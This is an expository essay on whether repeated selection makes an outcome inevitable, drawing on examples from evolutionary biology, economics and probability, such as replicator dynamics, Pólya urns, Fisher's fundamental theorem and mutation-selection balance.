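# Does repeated selection make an outcome inevitable? How to judge the claim

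## The claim of inevitability and the ideas needed to judge it

Selection is any repeated process in which some types make up a growing share of a population because they do better by some measure. The types may be variants of a gene, firms, trading rules or strategies in a game, and the measure may be surviving offspring, profit or payoff. Charles Darwin set out the best-known case, natural selection, in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Economists, game theorists and writers on the future of civilisation have since applied the same reasoning to their own subjects.

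Many writers on repeated selection argue that if types differ, the differences pass from one round to the next, and the same filter stays in place, then enough rounds must produce the outcome the filter favours. In their view, nobody has to plan or want that outcome, and it is only delayed if the favoured type starts out rare or has a small advantage. This claim is stronger than a forecast because the result is supposed to follow logically from the three conditions.

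### Who has made the claim

The claim is older than Darwin's book. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish naturalist, published a version of natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a work on naval timber. He later wrote that he had seen it at a glance as "an axiom" that unprejudiced readers would admit once someone pointed it out. Darwin argued for natural selection at length, with evidence, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, finds in Darwin's summary of the theory a formal deduction that if the conditions hold, "a certain outcome is assured".

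Calling a process an algorithm, as Dennett does with natural selection, does not settle which outcome it will have. He defines an algorithm as a procedure that works in any material, consists of simple and mindless steps, and has "guaranteed results". His model is the knockout tournament, which always yields exactly one winner but does not guarantee that the winner is more skilled than the others. If 1,024 people hold a knockout tournament in coin-tossing, one of them is certain to win ten tosses in a row, and that person is no likelier than anyone else to win the next toss. In a tennis tournament the better players tend to go further, but the best player may sprain an ankle. Dennett therefore describes evolution as "guaranteed to tend" towards certain results, and he rejects the idea that it is a procedure for producing human beings. Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, adds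 that opening a can also has all three of Dennett's features, and that its result is guaranteed only if other things are equal.

In economics the argument goes back to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian wanted to show that economists can predict what markets will look like even though business people cannot know in advance which decision will earn the most. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on different roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can say with certainty where travellers will still be moving later, even though the travellers chose their roads at random.

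Three years later, Milton Friedman used natural selection among firms to defend a stronger assumption, that firms behave as if they maximised their returns. In Alchian's account, a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors to survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the argument from these two economists to later claims that asset markets eliminate irrational investors, and conclude that the hypothesis "needs to be qualified".

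The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) argues in *Evolution* that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". He bases this on convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, rather than on a theorem. He infers from such cases that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". Flight, for instance, evolved at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs, the group that includes birds, and he thinks it may have evolved four times. Such repetition is evidence about how often an outcome occurs under conditions on Earth. Other biologists, most notably Stephen Jay Gould, draw the opposite conclusion from the same record.

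The blogger Scott Alexander gives a darker version in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argues that in a competition for one thing, those who sacrifice some other value to gain an edge prosper and those who refuse die out, until competitors have given up every value they could trade away. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Perfect Competition* that this follows mathematically if competition is perfect. Since plenty of value remains, he concluded that competition is imperfect. He also wrote that people reach the pessimistic view by holding a system's conditions fixed, assuming that participants will not coordinate and that those who do better will expand, and then extrapolating.

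### A takeover with a 1% advantage

An example with two types, A and B, illustrates the extrapolation. A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and its fitness is the factor by which its numbers multiply in one round. Offspring are always the same type as their parent. Type B has fitness 1, so its numbers stay the same, and type A has fitness 1.01. A population of one million starts with 1,000 members of type A, a share of 0.1%. After one round, there are 1,010 members of type A and still 999,000 of type B, so A's share has risen to about 0.101%.

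To write this in general, let *x* be the share of A, *a* the fitness of A and *b* the fitness of B. The average fitness of the population is *m* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*. The share of A in the next round is then *xa*/*m*, and the change in its share is

*x*(*a* − *m*)/*m*.

So a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population average. Theorists call this rule replicator dynamics. Under it, a takeover is slow at the start and at the end. While A is rare, its share grows by almost 1% of itself in each round, which is a very small gain because the share is small. A gains fastest when it makes up half the population, at about a quarter of a percentage point per round. Towards the end, growth slows again because the average fitness is close to A's own and few members of B are left to displace.

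The arithmetic is simpler with odds. The odds of A are the number of As for each B, or *x*/(1 − *x*). One round multiplies the As by 1.01 and the Bs by 1, so it multiplies the odds by 1.01, however common A already is. After *t* rounds the odds are the starting odds times 1.01 to the power *t*.

At a share of 0.1% the odds are 1 to 999, and at 99.9% they are 999 to 1. Moving from the first to the second multiplies the odds by 999 × 999, or 998,001. If the odds grow by 1% each round, this takes ln 998,001 / ln 1.01 = 13.8135 / 0.00995, or about 1,390 rounds.

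| Share of A | Odds of A to B | Rounds since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 232 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 473 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 694 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 915 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1,156 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,388 |

After 200 rounds, A is still below 1% of the population and may look unimportant, yet it is on course to replace B. A rarer start or a smaller advantage only delays this. If A starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, it reaches 99.9% after about 2,080 rounds, which is half as long again. If its advantage is a tenth as large, 0.1% per round, it needs about 13,800 rounds. Most claims of inevitability rest on the intuition that a steady advantage eventually wins, however small it is and however rare A is at the start, and in this example the intuition is correct.

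The example has two resting points, which are states the process does not leave unless disturbed. One is a share of 100%, and the other is a share of zero, because a population with no As cannot produce any under these rules. Each resting point has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process reaches it. Here the basin of the 100% state contains every starting share above zero, so the basin of the zero state contains only zero. Other growth rules may produce several large basins, in which case where the process ends depends on where it starts.

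In this model, A's share never equals exactly 100%. Saying that it "reaches" 100% means that it settles there in the mathematical sense, getting as close as anyone cares to specify and staying that close. For two types with these fixed fitnesses, inevitability is a theorem, because any positive number multiplied by 1.01 often enough will exceed any given bound.

### What the calculation takes for granted

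Dennett distinguishes two parts of Darwin's long argument. One is a logical demonstration that a certain kind of process would have a certain kind of outcome, and the other is an empirical demonstration that nature had met the conditions for it. The takeover calculation is purely logical. Dennett compares such a logical demonstration to the advice to buy low and sell high, which makes everyone who follows it rich, although nobody can tell whether the conditions hold until it is too late to act. The two-type example assumes constant fitness, a best type that is already present, a steady environment, a population too large for luck to matter, and enough time. Each of these conditions should be checked before accepting that a real outcome is inevitable.

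Constant fitness means that A keeps its 1% advantage whether it is rare or common, but advantages often change as a type spreads. In markets, as Blume and Easley note, prices shift as capital moves between firms, and this can change how the firms rank by profit. A can also do better than B in every round without ever taking over. Suppose that A's advantage is 1% in the first round, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth in the third, and 1/n² of it in round n. A's odds then never rise by as much as 2% in total, so if it began at 0.1% of the population, it never gets past about 0.102%. The phrase "the filter keeps favouring A" describes both this case and the takeover.

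The example also assumed that A was present from the start and that nothing better would arrive later. If A's share is zero, its odds are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by 1.01. Alchian made the same point about firms: success goes to the best of the actions that people have tried, which may not include the best possible action. If a type C with a 2% advantage over B later appears and becomes established, A's share will fall relative to C's in every round, even if A has already almost eliminated B.

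A steady environment is separate from constant fitness, because conditions can change for reasons unrelated to how common each type is. In Alchian's story, someone moves the petrol to a different road. The travellers who had been lucky now come to a halt and some of the stranded ones set off again, although none has changed course. Dennett imagines a tournament whose four rounds are, in order, tennis, chess, golf and billiards. It still produces a winner, but there is no reason to expect that person to be especially good at any of the four.

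The calculation left out luck by assuming that 1,000 As would become exactly 1,010. That is a fair approximation for large numbers, but a new type usually starts with a single member. If that member has a fitness of 1.01, it leaves 1.01 offspring only on average, and it may leave none. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) describes a laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* in which researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day and later destroy the rest. If only one cell carries a new mutation at the transfer, it has a 99% chance of being left behind, however useful the mutation is.

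Time is the easiest condition to forget, because the theorem concerns a limit, which may take any number of rounds to approach. Darwin granted that natural selection does not have an indefinite period in which to work, and Dennett takes this to mean that geological evidence of too short a past would have refuted his theory. The time needed for 1,390 rounds depends on the length of a round. The *E. coli* in the experiment go through about 500 generations in 75 days, so they would need roughly seven months. People, at 25 years to a generation, would need about 35,000 years. Firms that reinvest their profits once a year would need 1,390 years, with the same 1% advantage every year.

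## State exactly what is said to be inevitable

In the takeover example, the statement that A's victory is inevitable combines five claims, all of them true: A's share eventually settles, its final value is predictable, it reaches that value from every starting share above zero, it is certain to do so, and it does so within a known time. In most other processes only some of these claims hold, so anyone who calls an outcome inevitable should say which ones they mean.

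Even the claim that a process settles somewhere can be false. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) complains that economists rely on equilibrium but often say too little about how an economy would get there. It might take an astronomically long time, get stuck in a worse state, or cycle forever. Diamond, for instance, should eventually turn into graphite, but so slowly that in practice it stays diamond.

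### Certain to settle, but not at any particular place

The Pólya urn is an example of a process that is certain to settle, but not at a value anyone can name in advance. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with one more of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Neither colour has an advantage, since every ball in the urn is equally likely to gain a copy.

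The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, so the probability of one of each, in either order, is also 1/3. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls.

The same is true after any number of draws. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, regardless of the order of the colours, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), which does not depend on *k*. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

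Yet the share of red settles in each run. On average the next draw leaves the share unchanged, and each added ball changes it less as the urn fills. Pemantle (2007) states in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share settles with probability one, and that its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One run may end near 80% red and another near 37%. Early draws have the most effect on where a run ends. If the urn reaches 50 red and 50 blue balls, the final share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of one half, and if it reaches 5,000 of each, within about half a point. Someone who starts watching a run late sees a share that hardly moves and may conclude that it was always going to end there.

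Small changes to the rule give different results. Suppose that drawing a red ball adds two reds, while drawing a blue ball adds one blue. *A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) explains that red's share then tends to 100% almost surely, although blue may lead for a while. In another version, the person draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and adds one ball of the majority colour. Pemantle shows that one colour's share then tends to 100% almost surely. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that colour is equally likely to be red or blue.

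Bernard Friedman, another mathematician, studied urns in which each draw adds balls of both colours. If every draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red settles at exactly one half, although most people expect early luck to decide the result, as it does in Pólya's urn. When the urn is 90% red, the new balls are on average only 89.92% red, so they pull the share down very slightly. At the rate Pemantle gives, halving the imbalance takes more than 10^150 times as many draws as have already been made, so nobody could ever observe the even split, even though it is certain in the limit.

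| Balls added after each draw | Where the share of red settles, almost surely | What an observer can say beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One of the drawn colour | Anywhere from 0 to 1, with equal probability | The share will settle |
| One of the majority colour among three draws | 0 or 1 | One colour will take over |
| Two if red, one if blue | 1 | Red will take over |
| 1,000 of the drawn colour, one of the other | 1/2 | The colours will balance, but far too slowly to matter |

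### Surely, almost surely, and by when

The rules of Pólya's urn allow a run in which the share never settles. A short series of blues could be followed by a long series of reds, then a still longer series of blues, and so on for ever. All such runs together have probability zero, so the share settles almost surely rather than surely. This difference seldom matters in practice, where it is much more important to know whether an almost sure outcome will arrive by a given date.

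*Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* (2026) treats whether a process settles and how quickly it settles as separate questions. A process settles almost surely if, for any margin of error, the probability that it ever strays outside that margin after round *n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. That probability may shrink slowly.

The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) gives an example in which a process in state 0 moves to state 1 with the same probability in every round. If that probability is 1%, the process will almost surely move eventually, and the average wait is 100 rounds. But there is a 37% chance that it is still waiting after 100 rounds, and the chance of a move reaches 99% only after 459 rounds. No finite number of rounds makes the move certain. The reasoning also depends on the probability staying the same. If it is 1/4 in the first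 round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the process has a 50% chance of staying in state 0 for ever.

Reaching a state is also different from staying there. In the textbook's example, the process can return from state 1 to state 0. If it returns with probability 0.1% per round, it will almost surely reach state 1 and almost surely leave it again, so a forecast that either event is inevitable would be correct. Over the long run, the process spends about 91% of its time in state 1.

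### Robust, contingent and path-dependent outcomes

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the term "equilibrium explanation" for an explanation in which the outcome follows from many different starting points. His example is a marble that someone releases at the rim of a bowl. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever the person lets go, so we can explain where it ended up without knowing where it started.

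An outcome can also be nearly certain because its starting point hardly varies. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, imagines a bowl with two wells and a right-handed person who almost always releases a marble on the right. The marble almost always ends in the right-hand well, but a left-handed person would get the other result. A claim of inevitability that holds in one market or on Earth may therefore fail in another market or on another planet, where the usual starting point may be different.

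Some outcomes become robust only part of the way through a process. Kim Sterelny calls this conditional inevitability, meaning that every route that passes through a certain condition leads to the outcome. Wong reads Conway Morris as arguing that humans were inevitable once life had begun, while leaving open whether life was likely to begin. On a smaller scale, sabre teeth evolved among both marsupial and placental mammals, which is evidence that predators with a mammal's skull tend to evolve them. It is much weaker evidence about whether life was likely to produce mammal skulls.

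Biologists usually call an outcome contingent if it could have been different. The philosopher John Beatty found two meanings of the word in Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. In some passages, Gould restarts from identical conditions and still expects a different result, which Beatty calls unpredictability. Pólya's urn is unpredictable in this sense. In others, Gould changes an early event and expects everything that follows to change, which Beatty calls causal dependence. The bowl with two wells is an example, because moving the hand changes where the marble ends up.

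Wong points out that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable. If every train to Paris has to pass through Lille, arriving in Paris depends on reaching Lille, but the arrival is still assured if the trains always get that far. Judging whether an outcome was inevitable therefore requires asking how likely the earlier event was, as well as whether the outcome depended on it. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, add that natural selection can itself produce both of Beatty's kinds of contingency, for example when the result depends on the order in which mutations arise. Strong selection therefore does not prove that the outcome could not have been different.

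In common use, path dependence means that the final result depends on early events even when the rules stay the same. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that this usage has become too loose, and first separates dependence in single periods from dependence in the long run. For example, in an urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw changes the odds for the next one, but the share of red always settles at one half. Page finds the same pattern in early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in any period depended on who had served before, but over time each man held it about equally often.

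Page also classifies processes by how much of the past a forecaster needs to know. A state-dependent process has a fixed, finite set of possible states, and the forecaster needs to know only the current one. In a "phat-dependent" process (an anagram of "path"), the forecaster needs to know which events have happened but not their order. Pólya's urn is phat-dependent because drawing red-red-blue leaves the same balls in the urn as drawing blue-red-red. Page reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too.

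According to one theorem, the long-run frequencies of a process's outcomes do not depend on how it started if it has finitely many states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Page concludes that anyone who claims a lasting effect of history has to show that one of these conditions fails. A process that meets all the conditions may still never come to rest, as the two-state example above shows. The frequencies may also take a long time to settle, and Page notes that with a very large number of states, the wait may be too long for the prediction to mean anything.

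### How the level of description changes the verdict

Describing an outcome more broadly can make it more certain. In Pólya's urn, the probability that the final share of red falls within a range equals the width of that range. The share ends between 62% and 64% with probability 2%, and between 5% and 95% with probability 90%. It is certain to end between 0% and 100%, but only because that range includes every possible share.

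The same evolutionary process can make a general outcome nearly certain and a specific version of it very unlikely. In an invented example, 100 lineages each have an independent 5% chance of evolving some kind of eye. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, but for any particular lineage it is still 5%. If eyes come in ten equally likely designs, the probability that a particular lineage evolves a particular design is 0.5%.

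Leaving the route out of the claim also makes the outcome more probable. Wong gives an example in which an outcome follows two earlier events, and the three steps have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The whole sequence has a probability of 7.2%, but two other routes lead to the same outcome and raise its total probability to 14%. A historian who multiplies the probabilities along the actual route will therefore make the outcome look more accidental than it was.

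A broad description is fair when it matches what selection rewards. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both extract beetle larvae from wood, the woodpecker with its beak and the aye-aye with a long thin finger. If selection rewards getting at the larvae, it makes sense to count the two as the same outcome, even though they differ anatomically. Page gives a historical example, the "manifest destiny" of the United States to expand across the continent. Whether gold seekers or farmers went first affected which regions filled up in the 1850s, but people might well have moved from Ohio to California without the gold strike. The broad description therefore suits someone asking whether the West would be settled at all, but not someone asking why a particular town grew.

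A description of the outcome is empty if it fits everything the process could plausibly produce. This often happens when someone widens the category afterwards to include whatever occurred. Conway Morris's phrase "something very like a human" could cover any large-brained animal that uses tools, or only an upright primate with language, and the two readings require very different evidence. "The fittest survive" is even emptier if survival is the only test of fitness. Whoever makes the claim should define the category in advance and name a possible result that falls outside it.

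It can also be true that a broadly described outcome is inevitable without a more specific one being inevitable. Dennett's tournament is certain to produce a winner, but not a skilled one. Similarly, an argument that some standard will dominate a market does not show that the best standard will, since an early lead may determine which one does.

### A loose claim made testable

Wong proposes that claims about contingency should name an outcome, the range of circumstances in which it might occur, and its probability across that range. Adding a deadline makes the claim about time explicit too. The statement "Competition inevitably drives out high-cost firms" is loose because it leaves out how high the costs must be, which markets it covers, and how long the process takes. If an inefficient firm is still in business after 30 years, a defender of the statement can always reply that the firm will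 fail later, or that it must be efficient in some hidden way.

A testable version, with figures chosen only for illustration, might read as follows:

> This claim covers industries with at least 50 firms, free entry and no subsidies. The "low-cost firms" in each industry are those with the lowest cost per unit in the starting year that together make half of that year's output. Within 20 years, in at least 95% of these industries, the low-cost firms will make at least 90% of whatever the original firms still produce.

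Because the ranking uses costs in the starting year, nobody can later define the survivors as the efficient ones. The deadline also lets us calculate how strong the filter would have to be. For the marked firms to go from half of the output to 90%, the ratio of their output to that of the rest must rise from 1 to 9. To do this in 20 years, they would have to grow about 11.6% a year faster than the rest. An economist could check after five years whether the gap in growth was close to that.

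Evidence can also count against the claim. If the claim is true and the industries are independent of one another, a random sample of 40 would contain at most two exceptions on average, and the probability of six or more would be at most about 1.4%. Ten exceptions would be strong evidence against it. Its defender could then propose a lower share or a later deadline, but that would be a new claim that needs a new test.

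## Check whether selection climbs a fixed scale of fitness

Many arguments for inevitability are based on the idea that each type has a fixed place on a scale of fitness and every round of selection moves the population up the scale, so the population must eventually reach the top. The geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher gave this idea its best-known mathematical form in 1930, in a result he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared with the second law of thermodynamics. In one case, average fitness can only rise, but each step of the short proof depends on a condition that a real process may not meet.

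### The case in which average fitness can only rise

The proof uses an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, which describes how the average of any trait changes in one round. Let type *i* have share *x*ᵢ, fitness *f*ᵢ and trait value *z*ᵢ, which might be its body weight. As before, *m* is the average fitness of the population. After one round, the offspring of type *i* make up a share *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*m* of the population. Their average trait value is *z*ᵢ′, which may differ from their parents' value. The population's average trait value therefore goes from *Z* = Σ*x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ to *Z*′ = Σ(*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*m*)*z*ᵢ′. Subtracting, and separating the change in shares from the change between parents and offspring, gives

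*Z*′ − *Z* = Σ(*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*m* − *x*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ(*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*m*)(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ).

The sum with the changed shares is the selection term. It equals Cov(*f*, *z*)/*m*, where the covariance is the average of *fz* minus the product of the averages of *f* and *z*. The term is positive when types with high trait values tend to have high fitness. The other sum is the mutation term, which is zero if offspring are exactly like their parents.

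Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. If there is no mutation and each type's fitness stays constant, the equation becomes

*m*′ − *m* = Var(*f*)/*m*.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives Fisher's result in this form. A variance is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every member of the population has the same fitness. Average fitness therefore rises in every round until no differences remain.

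Suppose three types have fitness 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. The average fitness is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0045, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.0045/1.05, or about 0.0043. Direct calculation gives the same rise, since the new shares are 57.1%, 31.4% and 11.4%, with an average fitness of 1.0543. The middle type's share grows at first because its fitness is above average, but shrinks once the average passes 1.1. In the limit, only the type with fitness 1.2 remains.

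That type is the best one present at the start, but as with Alchian's firms, it need not be the best possible. This kind of selection also uses up the variation that drives it, so the climb slows as the best type takes over.

### What a quantity that can only rise proves

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that can only move in one direction as a process runs, and that stops moving only at resting points. Average fitness is one in the example above. The population therefore can't cycle, because returning to an earlier state would require its average fitness to fall back to an earlier value. Finding such a quantity supports a claim that a process must settle.

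Game theorists have a similar tool, called a potential. A game has one if a single function of all the players' choices changes by exactly what a player gains or loses whenever that player alone switches. If players switch only when they gain, every switch raises the potential. The switching therefore has to stop when there are finitely many combinations of choices.

The potential can rise while the players become worse off on average. Suppose ten drivers choose between a motorway, which always takes 10 minutes, and a lane, which takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. They start with five on each. The first driver to leave the motorway makes six on the lane and saves 4 minutes. The next three to switch save 3, 2 and 1 minutes. The tenth driver would gain nothing by switching and stays on the motorway. If *n* drivers use the lane, the potential is −[1 + 2 + … + *n* + 10(10 − *n*)].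 Over the four switches it rises from −65 to −55, while the average journey lengthens from 7.5 to 9.1 minutes.

The potential also doesn't have to reach its highest value. Suppose two colleagues each gain 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use an old one, and nothing if their formats differ. Their shared gain is a potential for this game. If both use the old format, either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone, so they both keep it, and the potential stays at a local peak of 1 instead of reaching 2. A Lyapunov function or a potential therefore supports the claim that a process will settle, but where it settles needs a separate argument.

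### Mutation leaves a mixture of types

When offspring can differ from their parents, the mutation term in Price's equation is no longer zero. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so the term is usually negative, and average fitness can fall even while selection favours the fitter types.

Suppose type A has fitness 2 and type B has fitness 1. One in five of A's offspring is a B, and B's offspring are always Bs. An A then leaves 1.6 As and 0.4 Bs on average, while a B leaves one B. These numbers form the selection-mutation matrix:

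| | From each A | From each B |
|---|---|---|
| As in the next round | 1.6 | 0 |
| Bs in the next round | 0.4 | 1 |

If the population starts with 100 As, the next round has 160 As and 40 Bs, so the share of A drops to 80%. It is 71% after two rounds and 66% after three, and it settles at 60%. In a population that starts with 10% As, the share rises toward the same value. With 60 As and 40 Bs, one round produces 96 As and 64 Bs, which is 1.6 times as many of each. A mixture that the matrix multiplies by a single number is an eigenvector, and the number, here 1.6, is its eigenvalue. The population approaches the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, because every other component of the starting mixture grows more slowly.

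At 60% the average fitness is also 1.6, and Price's equation shows why it stays there. The variance is 0.24, so selection alone would raise the average by 0.24/1.6 = 0.15. The As produce three quarters of all offspring, and a fifth of those offspring lose one unit of fitness through mutation, which lowers the average by 0.15. Biologists call this state mutation-selection balance. A population that starts with only As has an average fitness of 2, so repeated selection and mutation lower its average to 1.6.

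The same thing can happen in a laboratory. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit member of a population of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Its descendants grew in the same conditions, and their fitness declined to that of the original population. The likely explanation is that the isolate was a rare type in a balanced mixture and that mutation rebuilt the mixture.

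The amount of mutation decides how common the best type remains. In the example with A and B, the balance is as follows:

| Share of A's offspring that are Bs | Share of A at balance | Average fitness at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2 |
| 5% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 50% or more | 0% | 1 |

Bull and colleagues explain the last row with a type's replacement rate, which is its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that do not mutate. When half of A's offspring are Bs, A replaces itself at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as B. They call this point the error threshold. At higher mutation rates A disappears, even though each A still leaves twice as many offspring as a B. The population survives because the Bs keep reproducing. If Bs occasionally mutate into As, A never vanishes completely, but when such back mutation is rare, A becomes so scarce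 that the difference hardly matters in practice.

A small amount of mutation can cancel a small advantage. In the takeover example, a fitness of 1.01 was enough for A to replace B. If 0.1% of A's offspring were Bs, A would instead settle at about 90% of the population. If 1% were Bs, A would produce new As at a rate of 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, below B's rate of 1, so A would not take over.

### Survival of the flattest

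With many types, the effect of mutation depends on which types lie nearby. Biologists picture this as a landscape where similar genotypes lie close together and height represents fitness. On a narrow peak, almost every mutation greatly reduces fitness, while on a broad one, most mutants do nearly as well as their parents. A population on a low, broad peak can therefore outgrow one on a high, narrow peak, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

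Harris gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak of height *f*. Let *v* be the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the peak, and let *d* be the number of directions in which genotypes can vary. At balance, the population grows in each round by the factor

*f* × (2/(2 + *v* + √(*v*² + 4*v*)))^(*d*/2).

The table applies this to a narrow peak of height 2 and a peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide.

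| Typical mutation, relative to the narrow peak's width | Directions of variation | Growth on the narrow peak | Growth on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Equal | 1 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| One tenth | 10 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

When mutations are small and occur in a single direction, the high peak wins. The result reverses if the mutations are ten times as large, or if they stay small but can occur in ten directions. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* shows that, in a model with one sharp peak and one broad one, the population shifts abruptly to the broad peak as the mutation rate rises.

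Researchers first tested the prediction on computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes 40 pairs of populations, in which one member of each pair evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the population that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its partner. The researchers then made these partners compete at a range of mutation rates, and in all 12 pairs the slower copier won once the rate was high enough.

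Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, repeated the test with a living system. They let two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus with different histories adapt separately to the same hamster cells for about 100 generations. One population contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many that grew poorly. Viruses in the other grew at more even, intermediate speeds although they carried about twice as many mutations, which suggested that mutations harmed them less.

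When the researchers mixed the fast and robust populations in equal numbers, the fast one won. They then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. The robust population did steadily better as the dose rose, and it won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A different mutation-causing chemical also helped the robust population compete.

Sequencing suggests that the robust population didn't win simply by keeping the chemical out of its genome, since after treatment it still carried more mutations than the fast population. In a separate test, the researchers grew 24 lineages from each population through repeated bottlenecks, which let harmful mutations build up. The fast lineages lost more fitness, and a typical harmful mutation did an estimated seven or so times as much damage in them. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence of how often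 it matters in nature, because the highest doses cut the yield of virus about a thousandfold.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, alongside speed of reproduction. On that definition the fittest still win, although the phrase "survival of the flattest" can suggest that selection has favoured the less fit. Anyone predicting a winner has to measure both components beforehand. If fitness and mutation rates stay constant, the long-run outcome is still predictable, but it depends on the growth rate of a whole group of related types rather than that of its best member.

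### What Fisher's theorem is about

Fisher's own theorem concerned genes in sexually reproducing populations, where offspring do not copy either parent's full set of genes. He therefore used only the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that can be predicted by adding up the average effects of individual genes. Later work found that a population's average fitness can fall, although many readers had taken the theorem to mean that it always rises. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* gives two causes of such a fall: types can affect one another's fitness, and recombination can break up favourable combinations of genes.

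Price offered a different reading in 1972, now the usual one, in which the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in average fitness. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows this division by writing average fitness as the sum of each gene's frequency times its average effect. Natural selection changes the frequencies. If the average effects stay the same, the resulting change in average fitness equals the additive genetic variance, so it cannot be negative. Changes in the average effects, whether from the weather, competitors or other genes in the population, go in a separate term, which can be positive or negative.

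The separate term can be the larger of the two. In an example from *The purpose of adaptation*, selfish individuals always do better than others, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. As an invented illustration, suppose selfish individuals have fitness 1.6 − *s* and the rest have fitness 1.5 − *s*, where *s* is the share of selfish individuals. At *s* = 50%, the average fitness is 1.05. Selection raises *s* to 52.4%, which would add 0.0024 to the average if each type's fitness stayed the same. But the extra selfishness lowers everyone's fitness by 0.0238, so the average falls by 0.0214.

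Fisher seems to have intended the narrower reading. According to Frank, Fisher wrote in 1941 that he had never made a claim about the evolution of average fitness, and he wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept attributing one to him. Price and later Warren Ewens accepted Fisher's algebra but doubted that the part he isolated should be called natural selection, because selection changes gene frequencies, which often changes the average effects that Fisher held constant. Frank defends the separation as a way to isolate one cause, much as a physicist might separate gravity from friction, but he sees no way to resolve the dispute.

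In *Back to the fundamentals*, Hancock and Cardinale (2024) reject Basener and Sanford's claim that the theorem is incomplete because it leaves out mutation. They argue that it applies to any evolving population. This is compatible with the fall in fitness in the example with A and B, because a theorem about the part of the change due to selection can hold while mutation lowers fitness overall. But in the same year, Ewens raised new doubts about whether the version for a single gene is correct.

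A field study shows how much the distinction can matter. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) grew families of partridge pea, a wild annual plant, at three sites in Minnesota and Iowa. They measured fitness as seeds produced per seed planted, and replanted the same families in later years to separate the effects of conditions and selection. At one Minnesota site, average fitness in 2016 was 1.40, and selection among the families would have raised it to 1.75 if conditions had stayed the same. In 2017, the same families averaged only 0.85. The offspring of the 2016 plants averaged 0.94 that year, still below their parents' average of 1.40 in 2016.

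Across the sites and years, the gains from selection were generally well below what the theorem predicted, and differences between years usually had a larger effect. Shaw and colleagues calculated the gain from selection as a variance divided by a mean, which could not be negative, so the size of the gain is more informative than its sign.

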